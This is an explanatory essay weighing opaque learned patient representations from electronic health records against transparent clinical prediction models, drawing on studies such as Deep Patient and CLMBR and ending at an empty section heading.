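# Opaque patient representations and the case for transparent models in clinical prediction

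## Patient records, learned representations and downstream models

Hospitals and researchers apply machine learning to electronic health records (EHRs) to estimate how likely a patient is to fall ill, return to hospital or die. The estimate depends heavily on the patient representation, the form in which the record enters the prediction model. One option is a list of named clinical facts, such as age, past diagnoses and current drugs. Another is a learned representation (also called an embedding or patient vector), a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that a trained neural network computes from the record. The individual numbers have no assigned clinical meaning.

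Critics object that neither clinicians nor auditors can inspect such a list, and they prefer regression models, decision trees or Bayesian networks that work on named clinical facts. A position paper, *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025), argues that a black box, a model whose workings nobody can follow, may owe its accuracy to spurious correlations that stay hidden until they cause errors in practice. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) objects more narrowly that the networks place similar patients near one another but give clinicians no name for the resulting group, no measure of its size and no way to remove a patient who does not belong in it. According to *X-FEMR* (2026), methods for explaining the largest recent models after the fact remain "largely unexplored".

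The case for learned representations rests on the limits of variables chosen by experts. In *Representation Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Weng and Szolovits (2019) grant that such variables make models interpretable, but add that the method is hard to scale and may miss patterns in complicated data. The critics' position paper partly agrees, accepting that simple scores may lose accuracy on complex datasets.

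### What a health record holds

An electronic health record (EHR) is a time-stamped history of a patient's diagnoses, drugs, tests, procedures and notes, kept to track the patient's care. Si, Du and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep representation learning of patient data from Electronic Health Records (EHR)*, a review of 49 studies, that people rarely select or audit an EHR's contents with later analysis in mind.

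Much of the record consists of codes, and there are many of them. The same illness can also be recorded in several ways. In *Deep Patient*, Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) give the example of type 2 diabetes, which may appear as the diagnosis code 250.00, as a haemoglobin A1c result (a measure of average blood sugar) above 7.0, or only in a doctor's note. A program that counts diagnosis codes will miss a patient whose diabetes appears only in the laboratory results. The code lists also change. The US diagnosis codes gained 190 entries and lost 30 on October 1, 2026, according to ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*. A model trained on the old list has no input for the new entries.

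A patient's record contains only a tiny fraction of the possible codes. In the hospital data that Miotto and colleagues used, about 1 percent of the cells in the table of patients by clinical descriptors were nonzero. A zero may mean that the patient does not have the condition, that nobody looked for it, or that another hospital holds the result.

Sicker patients tend to have fewer gaps in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care and compared the amount of data with the anaesthetists' grading of each patient's health. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as patients in class 1, who are healthy. Researchers who keep only well-documented patients therefore end up with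 a sicker sample than they may have intended.

The timing of a test also carries information. Hospitals routinely draw blood in the early morning so results are ready for the ward round, and a test at an odd hour often means somebody was worried. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, reports that the hour at which a clinician orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. It also describes critically ill patients whose recorded glucose rose and fell over 24 hours. Researchers first attributed this to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of the pattern to staff taking more samples from the sicker patients.

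*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that routine panels rarely measure all 39 of the substances it covers at once, and that the pattern of missing values may itself reflect the clinical situation. A model can use this pattern to become more accurate, but some of its accuracy then comes from the suspicions of the clinicians it is supposed to help. They can't easily tell this from a learned representation, which is a list of unnamed numbers.

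### From record to risk

Prediction from an EHR usually takes two steps. First, an encoder or a set of hand-written rules turns the raw record into a patient representation. A downstream model then uses that representation to estimate the risk of one outcome, such as death within a year. Si and colleagues found this workflow in most of the 49 studies they reviewed, and the most common use was disease prediction (31 studies).

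For decades, experts chose by hand the variables used to represent a patient. The CHADS2 score for stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, uses a handful of these variables. Count features need less judgement because a program tallies how often each named code appears in the record. For an invented patient, a 67-year-old woman with diabetes and heart failure, part of the representation might look like this.

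| Named feature | Times in record |
|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes, diagnosis code | 6 |
| Heart failure, diagnosis code | 2 |
| Metformin (diabetes drug), prescription | 9 |
| Furosemide (diuretic), prescription | 3 |
| Haemoglobin A1c, test ordered | 5 |
| Asthma, diagnosis code | 0 |
| Tens of thousands of further codes | nearly all 0 |

Anyone with clinical training can read the table and object to it. But it already leaves out much of the patient's record, including whether the heart failure came before or after the diabetes and whether the five haemoglobin A1c tests came back normal.

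An encoder might turn the same record into six numbers:

(0.12, 0.87, 0.05, 0.44, 0.91, 0.30)

Each of the six numbers depends on many of the counts together, so 0.87 does not stand for her diabetes, and one more furosemide prescription could change all six. The advantages are that the list is compact and that patients with similar histories are likely to get similar lists. The same six numbers can then serve as input to separate downstream models for stroke, kidney failure and readmission.

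Two kinds of downstream model are common baselines in this field, the standard methods that a new one has to beat. One is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability with the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−sum)). If the weight on heart failure codes is 0.4, each additional code multiplies the odds of the outcome by e^0.4, or about 1.5.

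Gradient-boosted trees add together the outputs of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Training adds each new tree to reduce the errors that the earlier ones left. The resulting model captures thresholds and combinations of inputs that a weighted sum misses, but its calculation is too long for a person to follow.

In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) compared a far larger model against both. Whether a person can follow a prediction depends on the representation as much as on the downstream model. A logistic regression over the six numbers above would have six legible weights, but nobody can name the quantities they multiply.

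### Measuring a prediction: AUROC and calibration

Most comparisons between representations use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model predicts risks of 0.8 and 0.4 for two patients who are later readmitted to hospital, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for three who are not. Matching each readmitted patient with each of the other three gives six pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly, all except the pair with risks of 0.4 and 0.5, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

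The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. If every prediction in the example were divided by ten, the AUROC would still be 0.83, although the highest predicted risk would fall from 80 percent to 8 percent. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, reveals this kind of error. If a model assigns a risk of 20 percent to each of 100 patients and about 20 of them have the outcome, it is well calibrated for that group. If 40 do, it has underestimated the risk by half. To check a whole model, researchers group patients by predicted risk and plot each group's average prediction against the share who had the outcome. Waxler and colleagues did this for the number of office visits, emergency visits and hospital admissions that each patient would have in the following year.

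A good ranking is enough for a doctor deciding which patients on a ward to see first, but deciding whether a 10 percent risk justifies a drug with side effects requires calibrated risk estimates.

### Deep Patient

The best-known early learned representation of whole records came from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, where Miotto and colleagues had access to the de-identified records of about 4.2 million patients. They kept the roughly 1.2 million patients with at least one coded diagnosis. The system could use data through the end of 2013 to predict new diagnoses in 2014.

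The team first counted how often each code for a diagnosis, drug, procedure or laboratory test occurred. For the free-text notes, software extracted medical terms, dropped those that the note negated ("no sign of pneumonia") and flagged those that concerned a relative. A topic model, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together, then reduced each note to 300 topic probabilities, which the team averaged for each patient. They removed descriptors that appeared in more than 80 percent of patients or in fewer than five patients, which cut the total from 60,238 to 41,072. They then trained the encoder on 704,587 patients.

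The encoder was a stack of three denoising autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input into a shorter list and then rebuilds the input from that list. In symbols, with x for a patient's descriptors scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

y = s(Wx + b)

z = s(Wᵀy + b′)

Here y is the shorter list and z is the reconstruction. W is a table of weights that the network uses to compress x and, transposed, to rebuild it. The terms b and b′ are constants, and s is the same S-shaped curve that logistic regression uses. With 41,072 inputs and 500 outputs, the first W alone has over 20 million entries. Training adjusts W, b and b′ to make z as close as possible to x, averaged over all patients. The cross-entropy, −Σ[xₖ log zₖ + (1 − xₖ) log(1 − zₖ)], measures how far z is from x.

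In denoising, the training program sets a random fraction of the patient's descriptors to zero before each attempt, then scores the network's reconstruction against the complete original. For the invented woman of 67, it might remove the nine metformin prescriptions. To restore them, the network has to use the fact that people with diabetes codes and repeated haemoglobin A1c tests tend to take metformin. Miotto and colleagues chose the method partly because real records have similar gaps.

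The second autoencoder took the first one's 500 numbers as input, and the third took the second's 500 numbers and produced the patient vector. The training used no disease labels, so the same vector could be used for every disease.

The team used random forests as the downstream model, one for each disease. A random forest grows many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their outputs. Each forest had 100 trees and was trained on 200,000 patients who were not used to train the encoder. The team cut the list of diseases from 231 groups to 78. It dropped groups with too few cases, and a physician removed categories that were too general and conditions that no one could expect to predict from the record, such as injuries.

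The test covered 76,214 further patients and counted only diagnoses that were new to the patient. To isolate the effect of the representation, the researchers gave the same type of random forest six versions of each record: the raw descriptors, the Deep Patient vector, and the outputs of four simpler compression methods.

| Representation | Entries per patient | Mean AUROC | Mean F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
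| Raw descriptors | 41,072 | 0.659 | 0.084 |
| Gaussian mixture model | 200 | 0.632 | 0.072 |
| K-means clustering | 500 | 0.672 | 0.093 |
| Independent component analysis | 100 | 0.695 | 0.101 |
| Principal component analysis | 100 | 0.696 | 0.104 |
| Deep Patient | 500 | 0.773 | 0.181 |

Deep Patient raised average AUROC by 0.114 over the raw descriptors, a large gain, and had the highest AUROC for every disease except cancer of the brain and nervous system. For prostate cancer it reached 0.859, compared with 0.692 for the raw descriptors, and for diabetes with complications it reached 0.907, compared with 0.794. However, principal component analysis, a simpler standard technique that replaces the descriptors with 100 weighted sums, achieved about a third of the average gain. Every representation went into a random forest, so the experiment did not test how well a regression built for sparse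 counts would have done on the raw data.

The F-score, at 0.181, is less encouraging. It combines the share of flagged patients who develop the disease with the share of eventual cases that the model flags. For the score to be this low, at least one of these shares must be very low, so for a typical disease either most flags were false or most cases were missed. Everyone in the test also had at least ten earlier records and a new diagnosis in 2014. Given what Rusanov and colleagues found about who accumulates data, the results may not carry over to people who seldom see a doctor.

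The system predicted some common conditions poorly. The AUROC for hypertension, uncomplicated diabetes and disorders of blood fats stayed below 0.600 with every representation. Miotto and colleagues attribute this partly to their input data, which recorded how often a laboratory test was ordered but not its result. No encoder can recover results, such as blood sugar readings, that are missing from its input. Doctors also order these tests for many people at routine check-ups, so the number of tests does little to distinguish patients who have these conditions from those who don't.

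Deep Patient was opaque at both steps. An encoder turned each patient's record into unnamed numbers, and 7,800 decision trees turned those numbers into 78 risks. Miotto and colleagues conceded that features learned by neural networks are "not easily interpretable", and proposed pairing the system with a feature selection tool to help clinicians understand what drove a prediction. This opacity made the work famous outside medicine. In *There's A Dark Secret At The Heart Of Artificial Intelligence*, the journalist Will Knight used it as a leading example of a system that nobody really understands, and quoted the team's leader, Joel Dudley, on its performance compared with older methods: "This was just way better."

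### Models trained on sequences of events

Deep Patient counted events but discarded their order, which later encoders restored. Si and colleagues describe a move from autoencoders to recurrent networks, which read a record one event at a time, and then to transformers, the architecture behind chatbots, which relate all the events in a sequence to one another. Many current systems turn the record into a chronological string of diagnoses, drugs and results, and train the transformer to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. Such a network, trained on very many records and reused for many tasks, is called an EHR foundation model. The closest successor to Deep Patient is Apollo, which Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe in *A multimodal and temporal foundation model for virtual patient representations*. They trained and evaluated it on 25 billion records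 from 7.2 million patients, including images and text, and tested it on 322 tasks. Such models are also nearing clinical use. Epic, the largest American vendor of record software, plans to build one called Curiosity into its product in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). These models need not be large. Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, has only 2.2 million parameters. They trained it on the diagnoses of 402,799 British volunteers, the age at which each diagnosis was first recorded, and the volunteers' sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. It predicts more than 1,000 diseases with an average AUROC of about 0.76, falling to 0.70 ten years ahead, and its predicted rates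 closely match the observed numbers of cases. For diabetes it did worse than haemoglobin A1c alone, a blood marker that was not among its inputs.

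## Why a learned patient vector is hard to inspect

The newer encoders read more of the record than Deep Patient did, but they still turn it into unnamed numbers, so the critics' objection applies to them too. It rests on three premises:

1. Responsible use of a risk prediction requires certain checks.
2. A person can make those checks only if the model's inputs and the steps of its calculation are readable.
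3. A learned representation provides neither readable inputs nor readable steps.

If all three are true, nobody can responsibly act on a prediction that depends on a learned representation.

### The checks that clinicians and auditors need

Suppose a model gives the invented 67-year-old with diabetes and heart failure a 30 percent risk of readmission. Her doctor would first want to know whether the input is right. Bajor, Mesa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Embedding Complexity In the Data Representation Instead of In the Model* that staff often assign a diagnosis code as a guess, before they know the final diagnosis, and do not revise it later. Her two heart failure codes could be such guesses. The doctor would also ask whether the reason for the prediction fits this patient. A risk based on her three furosemide prescriptions means little if she took the drug for a problem that has since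 gone away. Finally, the doctor would consider what the model has not seen, such as treatment at another hospital or the recent death of the husband who sorted the patient's pills.

An auditor, who might work for a regulator or the hospital, examines the model across many patients and needs to know which facts drive the predicted risk, for which patients the model fails, and what changed between versions. *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* (Feehan, Owen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that detected pneumonia on X-rays from some hospitals but did worse on X-rays from others. The system was using the hospitals' identification tags, together with each hospital's rate of pneumonia, as a shortcut. The paper also reports that an international coalition of medicines regulators asked in 2021 for a "sufficient level of understandability" and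 for access to algorithms and the data behind them.

Some of these checks do not need a readable model. An auditor can compare a model's predictions with outcomes in each group of patients to find out which groups it fails for, and a clinician can spot a wrong diagnosis by opening the original record. But unless they can follow the calculation or run further experiments on the model, the auditor can't tell why it fails for a group, and the clinician can't tell how much the wrong diagnosis raised the predicted risk. The argument that checks require a readable model is therefore strongest for questions about reasons. Only experiments can show whether clinicians catch more errors with a readable model.

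### Complexity, secrecy and three senses of transparency

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses "black box" for models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend and for models that are proprietary. A vendor can make a secret ten-variable regression readable by publishing its ten weights and constant. But a reader who had all of Deep Patient's millions of weights still wouldn't know what any of its 500 outputs stood for. The objection to learned representations is about complexity, so it would stand even if every vendor published its code.

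Transparency, too, has more than one meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three:

- Simulatability: a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. One question in a decision tree might pick out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, for example.
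- Algorithmic transparency: people understand how the training procedure behaves. For a linear model, they can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. For a deep network, nobody can guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem.

A logistic regression that takes a 500-number embedding as its input is not decomposable. Lipton notes that decomposability rules out models with anonymous features, and every entry of an embedding is an anonymous feature. The regression itself is simulatable, since a person given the embedding could do the 500 multiplications by hand in an afternoon, and algorithmically transparent, since statisticians understand its training well. If the encoder counts as part of the model, the model has neither of these properties.

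The lack of decomposability is probably the most serious failure for a clinician, who can't judge whether a reason fits a patient without knowing what the inputs mean. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with two equally small decision trees that recognise images of digits. One tree uses human-designed features, such as the number of corners. A reader can see why it uses corners to separate 4s from 7s, since 4s have more. The other tree uses the brightness of single pixels. It is much more accurate, although it still gets only half the digits right, and it is not at all clear why it splits on those particular pixels.

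### How the numbers lose their clinical meaning

A learned patient vector is hard to inspect partly because it has far fewer entries than the records have codes, so several codes have to share each entry. The records that Bajor and colleagues used contained 31,589 different codes, and the embeddings they tested had between 10 and 1,000 entries, so even the largest had more than 30 codes per entry. In Deep Patient, the ratio was about 82 descriptors to one entry.

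The codes that share an entry may be unrelated, because training adjusts the encoder to reconstruct or predict records accurately, whether or not the entries make clinical sense. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied embeddings of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory measurements from 41,628 patients, and described the disease markers in them as entangled. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate the markers. An SAE is a network that rewrites an embedding as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Some of the resulting features corresponded to tubes, drains and traces of past surgery, which the team warns could confound predictions made from whole embeddings. Patients with drains are usually quite ill already, so a model could predict illness partly by detecting the drain, and nobody could tell this from the embedding itself.

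The mixing also increases deeper in the network. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) decomposed a transformer with 14.5 million parameters in the same way. At the input, 45.7 percent of the features responded to a single type of event, and the average feature responded to 2.9 types. Six layers further on, only 0.5 percent responded to a single type, and the average was 29.9. Of these deeper features, 92.2 percent still drew more than half of their activity from one broad category, such as drugs or laboratory tests, but these categories are too coarse to help a doctor. Only 21 percent of the features recurred when the researchers repeated the process from different random starting points, so a name for a feature in one run may not apply to anything in the next.

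A reader also loses the link between the vector and the events that produced it. In *Patient representation learning and interpretable evaluation using clinical notes*, Sushil, Šuster and colleagues (2018) built patient vectors from hospital notes with an autoencoder similar to Deep Patient's, and then tried to trace predictions back to individual words. They calculated how much the prediction changes with each entry of the vector and how much each entry changes with each word, and combined the two with the chain rule of calculus:

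∂o/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂o/∂zⱼ)(∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Here o is the prediction, zⱼ is an entry of the vector and xᵢ is the value for one word in the notes. For one male patient, the three words that most influenced the prediction of his sex were "woman", "female" and "she". Their absence implied that he was a man. In the examples for death within 30 days and within a year, most of the top words did not appear in the patient's notes. Missing words carry information, but a doctor who asks which facts about a patient raised the risk gets a list made up mostly of words that are not in the notes.

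Sushil and colleagues also measured how well the autoencoder's first layer could reconstruct each word. It did best on misspellings such as "potentiallly" and "forcal", while "bleed", "fall" and "stent" were among the words it reconstructed worst. More frequent words tended to have higher reconstruction error (rank correlation 0.87). Some of this is probably trivial, because a rare word is absent from nearly every patient's notes, so a network that always outputs zero for it will almost always be right. Even so, a doctor can't assume that the vector preserves a bleed described in the notes.

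### The rotation argument

We can't learn what an entry means from the weight that a downstream regression gives it, because the vector's axes are arbitrary for a linear model. If every patient's vector were rotated in the same way, the model could make the same predictions with different weights.

Let z be the patient vector, w the regression's weights and b its constant. The score is

s = wᵀz + b = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

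and the S-shaped curve turns s into a risk. Now let R be a rotation, a matrix that turns every vector by the same amount and leaves lengths unchanged. Rotations satisfy RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. If we rotate both the patient vector and the weights, we get

(Rw)ᵀ(Rz) = wᵀRᵀRz = wᵀz

The two models have different weights and different entries in the patient vector, but they give each patient the same score. Their risks, AUROC and calibration are therefore the same too, and no test on patients could distinguish them.

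A patient vector z = (2, 0) with weights w = (1, 1) and b = 0 gives a score of 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2. Rotating both the vector and the weights by 45 degrees gives z = (√2, √2) and w = (0, √2), and the score is still 0 × √2 + √2 × √2 = 2. But the first weight has fallen from 1 to 0, and the whole score now comes from the second entry instead of the first. An auditor who judged each entry's importance by its weight would therefore reach different conclusions about two models that make identical predictions.

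If we train new weights on the rotated vectors instead of rotating weights already chosen, whether we get the same rotated weights depends on the penalty, a term that many training procedures add to keep the weights small. With no penalty, the predictions stay the same even if we also stretch the axes, because every set of scores possible with the old axes is also possible with the new ones. With a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, the predictions still stay exactly the same under rotation, because rotation doesn't change that sum. In the example, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2 before the rotation and 0² + (√2)² = 2 after it.

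A lasso penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. In the example, rotation reduces this sum from 2 to about 1.41, so training on the rotated vectors may produce different weights and predictions. The same is true of the elastic net, a mixture of ridge and lasso that Bajor and colleagues used. Rescaling each entry to the same spread before fitting a ridge regression, a common step, also breaks the exact equality. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees depend on the axes as well, because each split usually uses a single entry. The downstream model therefore works better with some axes than with others, but this doesn't give the axes a clinical meaning.

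The encoder may also have preferred axes, since Deep Patient's S-shaped curve keeps every entry between 0 and 1, and a rotation could push some entries outside that range. The argument therefore shows only that a linear model's weights are no evidence of what the entries mean, not that the entries are meaningless.

The same mathematics applies to named features. Rotating age and the number of heart failure codes by 45 degrees would give two new inputs, one of them 0.71 × age − 0.71 × codes, and the predictions could stay exactly the same. But nobody has a reason to do this, because clinicians already use the original quantities. An embedding has no named quantities that would give a reason to prefer one set of axes over another.

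A learned patient vector makes it hard to audit a hospital's model updates. If the weight on heart failure codes drops from 0.4 to 0.1 in a regression on named features, an auditor can ask why. If the vendor retrains an encoder from a new random start, the axes of the vector may change completely, in which case the auditor can't learn anything by comparing the old weights with the new ones.

### Moving complexity into the representation

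Bajor and colleagues deliberately built a system of this kind. They trained an encoder on about 363 million diagnosis codes, drugs and laboratory tests from the records of 2.3 million patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The method, borrowed from language processing, treats a patient's record as a document and its codes as words. It finds a vector for each record that a simple network can use to predict the codes in that record. The team argued that such a vector can store complex relationships that the prediction model would otherwise have to represent, so researchers without expertise in machine learning could get good results from fast linear models.

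They tested this on three tasks: predicting breast cancer, the start of drug treatment for type 2 diabetes, and lung cancer in patients who had a lung biopsy. For each task, they trained a linear model and gradient-boosted trees on the embedding and, separately, on count features. If the linear model does better with the embedding than with the counts, the encoder must already have captured some of the thresholds and combinations that a weighted sum of the counts misses.

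For breast cancer, the linear model on the embedding did as well as the boosted trees on the counts. For lung cancer, its improvement over a linear model on the counts was more than half as large as the trees' improvement. For diabetes treatment, the embedding brought no improvement, but the counts already predicted this outcome so accurately that little improvement was possible.

The breast cancer result is good news for researchers who want quick models, but it also supports the critics. The linear model could match the boosted trees only because the thresholds and combinations were now in the encoder, where they are no easier to read. There is also no fixed formula for turning a patient's codes into a vector. Placing a new patient meant running the training algorithm for one more iteration with that patient's record added. A hospital could accurately describe the final step, logistic regression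 on the embedding, as a linear model, and a clinician might wrongly conclude that the whole system is transparent.

### Care processes in the vector

A vector can also reflect how worried clinicians were, because their worry affects when they order tests. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with the odds of being alive three years later, regardless of the result. They then compared how well a test's result and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test) predicted survival. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of the 174 tests where either one improved on a prediction from age, sex and race.

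The white blood cell count shows how strong the effect can be. Of patients with a normal count from a 4 am test, 85.4 percent survived. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when their count was abnormal, with 93.0 percent surviving after a low count and 91.4 percent after a high one. A 4 am test is a sign that clinicians were worried about the patient. By contrast, orders for cholesterol tests, which are common at routine check-ups, were associated with better survival.

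Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models that considered one type of test at a time, so their figures don't show how much of a modern encoder's accuracy comes from timing. But the Vanderbilt system, like Deep Patient, recorded only that a laboratory test took place, so all the laboratory information in both systems' vectors reflects what clinicians decided to order. If a hospital adds a test to its standard admission panel, every new patient's vector may change even though the patients are no sicker.

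Filling in missing test results does not fully hide which tests were done. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a network that estimates missing measurements, but acknowledges that the network's dense representations still give the prediction model partial access to information about which tests took place.

The most serious version of the problem is leakage, where the input already contains the outcome. Sainsbury and colleagues note that records from the end of a hospital stay may include orders for comfort care or the withdrawal of treatment. They predicted deaths in one intensive care dataset from the network's representation of each stay. The AUROC was 0.914 using the first 48 hours and 0.975 using the whole stay, and they treat the second result as contaminated.

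Named features make leakage easier to catch. Sushil and colleagues left discharge reports out of their data to keep a model from using text recording that the patient had died. When they trained a model directly on the words in the notes, the most influential words included "expired", "autopsy" and "morgue". A reader can tell from that list that something has gone wrong. The model trained on patient vectors relied more on the patient's general state, but they needed a special tracing method to find this out.

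### Race and sex in the vector

A patient vector can encode race and sex even when both are left out of the input. Sushil and colleagues predicted patients' sex from vectors of clinical notes, and the best vectors reached an F-score of 0.977. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports that an attacker could recover sex at a rate of 88 percent and diseases at a rate of 70 percent from unprotected vectors of clinical notes.

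Race is harder to recover. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) cites an earlier attempt to tell White from non-White patients by their notes, which reached an AUROC of only 0.62. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) took a language model that summarises hospital stays and tried to predict patients' recorded race from its internal vectors. With five groups of equal size, guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. A simple classifier was right about 32 percent of the time using the average of the vectors for all the words in the input, and about 23 percent using only the last vector. When the team retrained the model to remove race from the last vector, accuracy on that vector fell to 20.3 percent, close to chance, but accuracy on the average stayed at about 32 percent.

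Looking at patient vectors is not enough to find the sensitive attributes they encode. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) plotted X-ray embeddings in two dimensions and coloured the points by sensitive attributes. The plots showed no clear pattern, but simple classifiers could still predict the attributes from the embeddings.

A classifier can sometimes recover race from a patient vector even if the downstream model doesn't use it and no patient is harmed. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) tested three encoders for chest X-rays, all of which encoded age, race and sex. On the larger set of tests, how strongly an encoder captured a patient's demographics was almost unrelated to how vulnerable that patient was to leakage of private information. However, *Write It Like You See It* found that clinical notes differ detectably by patients' race, and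 that these differences lead models to make different recommendations.

Named features also carry demographic information. In experiments by Sushil and colleagues, the words of the notes predicted sex slightly better than the vectors did, with an F-score of 0.985. An auditor can find and delete words such as "herself" and "ovarian", but a vector has no entry for pronouns to delete. When the researchers kept only medical problems, treatments and tests, which removed the pronouns, the F-score fell to 0.750.

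### Large regressions are hard to read too

Lipton disputes the common claim that linear models are always easier to interpret than neural networks. A regression with enough terms, or a deep enough decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact network. For example, Bajor and colleagues used counts of codes as features. The full list had 31,520 codes, too many for their models to handle, and grouping similar codes still left between 3,639 and 4,535 features. A linear model with a weight for each feature would have too many weights for anyone to keep in mind at once.

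Naming a feature doesn't guarantee that its weight is easy to interpret, either. Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. In a record with thousands of overlapping codes, this kind of confusion can arise in many places. A linear model also sometimes needs heavily engineered inputs to match a neural network's performance, and these can be harder to understand than the raw events that the network uses.

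Opacity is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the task as well as on the type of model.

| Model | Inputs | Do the inputs have clinical names? | Can a person work out one patient's score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHADS2 stroke score | 5 | Yes | Yes, in seconds |
| Regression on grouped counts | About 4,000 | Yes | Yes, from the codes the patient has |
| Boosted trees on grouped counts | About 4,000 | Yes | Not in practice |
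| Regression on an embedding | 10 to 1,000 | No | Only once the encoder has produced the vector |

The regression on counts is easier to inspect for a single patient, because a code the patient doesn't have adds nothing to the score. The median woman with breast cancer in the Vanderbilt data had 168 recorded events, so her score has at most 168 terms, and her doctor could sort them by size and read the top ten. The whole model is too big for an auditor to take in, but the auditor can look up the weight on heart failure and judge whether it is plausible. The regression on an embedding may have far fewer weights, but no single weight corresponds to heart failure.

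## The case for using opaque representations anyway

Most defenders of learned representations accept that nobody can interpret a patient vector. They argue that encoders trained on very many patients predict better, especially for rare outcomes, and that careful testing can justify trusting a prediction even if nobody can follow the calculation.

### Learning from everyone to predict for a few

A hospital that wants to predict a rare outcome may have a few dozen past cases but tens of thousands of codes. A regression on code counts must learn from those cases alone that metformin, a diabetes code and repeated haemoglobin A1c tests all point to the same illness. An encoder can learn this from every patient in the hospital, including those who never had the outcome, so the downstream model has much less to learn.

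*Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique* (Steinberg, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with an encoder called CLMBR. The study used the records of 3.4 million patients at two Stanford hospitals and treated each record as a sequence of days, each with its own set of codes. The 21,664 codes covered diagnoses, procedures, drug orders and laboratory test orders. Like Deep Patient, CLMBR had no access to the test results.

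The team trained the encoder to predict which codes would appear on the patient's next recorded day. For each day, the network averages the vectors of that day's codes and adds the patient's age and the time since the previous recorded day. A recurrent layer combines this with a running summary of earlier days, and a final layer produces a patient vector of 400 or 800 numbers. From that vector the network calculates a probability pₖ for every code k. The probability it gives to the next day as a whole is

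P(next day) = ∏ pₖ (codes that appear) × ∏ (1 − pₖ) (codes that do not)

Suppose only three codes existed, and the network gave the invented 67-year-old a probability of 0.8 for furosemide, 0.3 for a haemoglobin A1c test and 0.1 for asthma. If the first two appear and asthma does not, the probability of that combination is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.216. Training adjusts the network to raise this probability across all patients and days. The formula assumes that codes on the same day are independent given the patient's history. Steinberg and colleagues concede that this is probably false, but the method worked well.

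They then froze the encoder and gave its vectors to logistic regression and gradient-boosted tree models. They trained on data up to the end of 2015 and tested the predictions on patients seen between August 2016 and August 2017.

| Outcome | Cases in the data | AUROC, counts | AUROC, CLMBR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal haemoglobin A1c in a patient without diabetes | 1,651 | 0.700 | 0.756 | 0.056 |
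| Death in hospital | 4,294 | 0.834 | 0.852 | 0.018 |
| Transfer to intensive care the next day | 8,094 | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.045 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 29,693 | 0.809 | 0.814 | 0.005 |
| Hospital stay of a week or more | 48,508 | 0.783 | 0.792 | 0.009 |

The average gain is 0.027, which the team reports as a relative improvement of 3.5 percent. Gains were largest for the three outcomes with the fewest cases, as expected from the argument about shared learning. The team also retrained the downstream models on samples of only 100 to 3,200 examples, of which 10 percent were cases. At the smallest sample sizes, the average advantage over counts rose to 19 percent.

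The best evidence that shared learning caused the gain is a control experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues trained the same type of network directly on each outcome, without first training it to predict the next day's codes. This network did worse than counts on four of the five outcomes. Learning a representation does not always help, since two older methods of learning vectors also usually did worse than counts.

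Logistic regression was the best downstream model for CLMBR's vectors. On counts, boosted trees outperformed it, by between 4 percent for readmission and 20.7 percent for death in hospital. The counts baseline in the table was therefore probably boosted trees in most cases, which clinicians can't follow either. A regression on the same counts would have fallen further behind CLMBR, although a careful modeller could build something better than a regression on thousands of raw codes. Later comparisons with simpler models cast doubt on how large the advantage is. Steinberg and colleagues did not test the vectors at other hospitals, and they warned that growing datasets might erase the gains.

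### Simulating a patient's future

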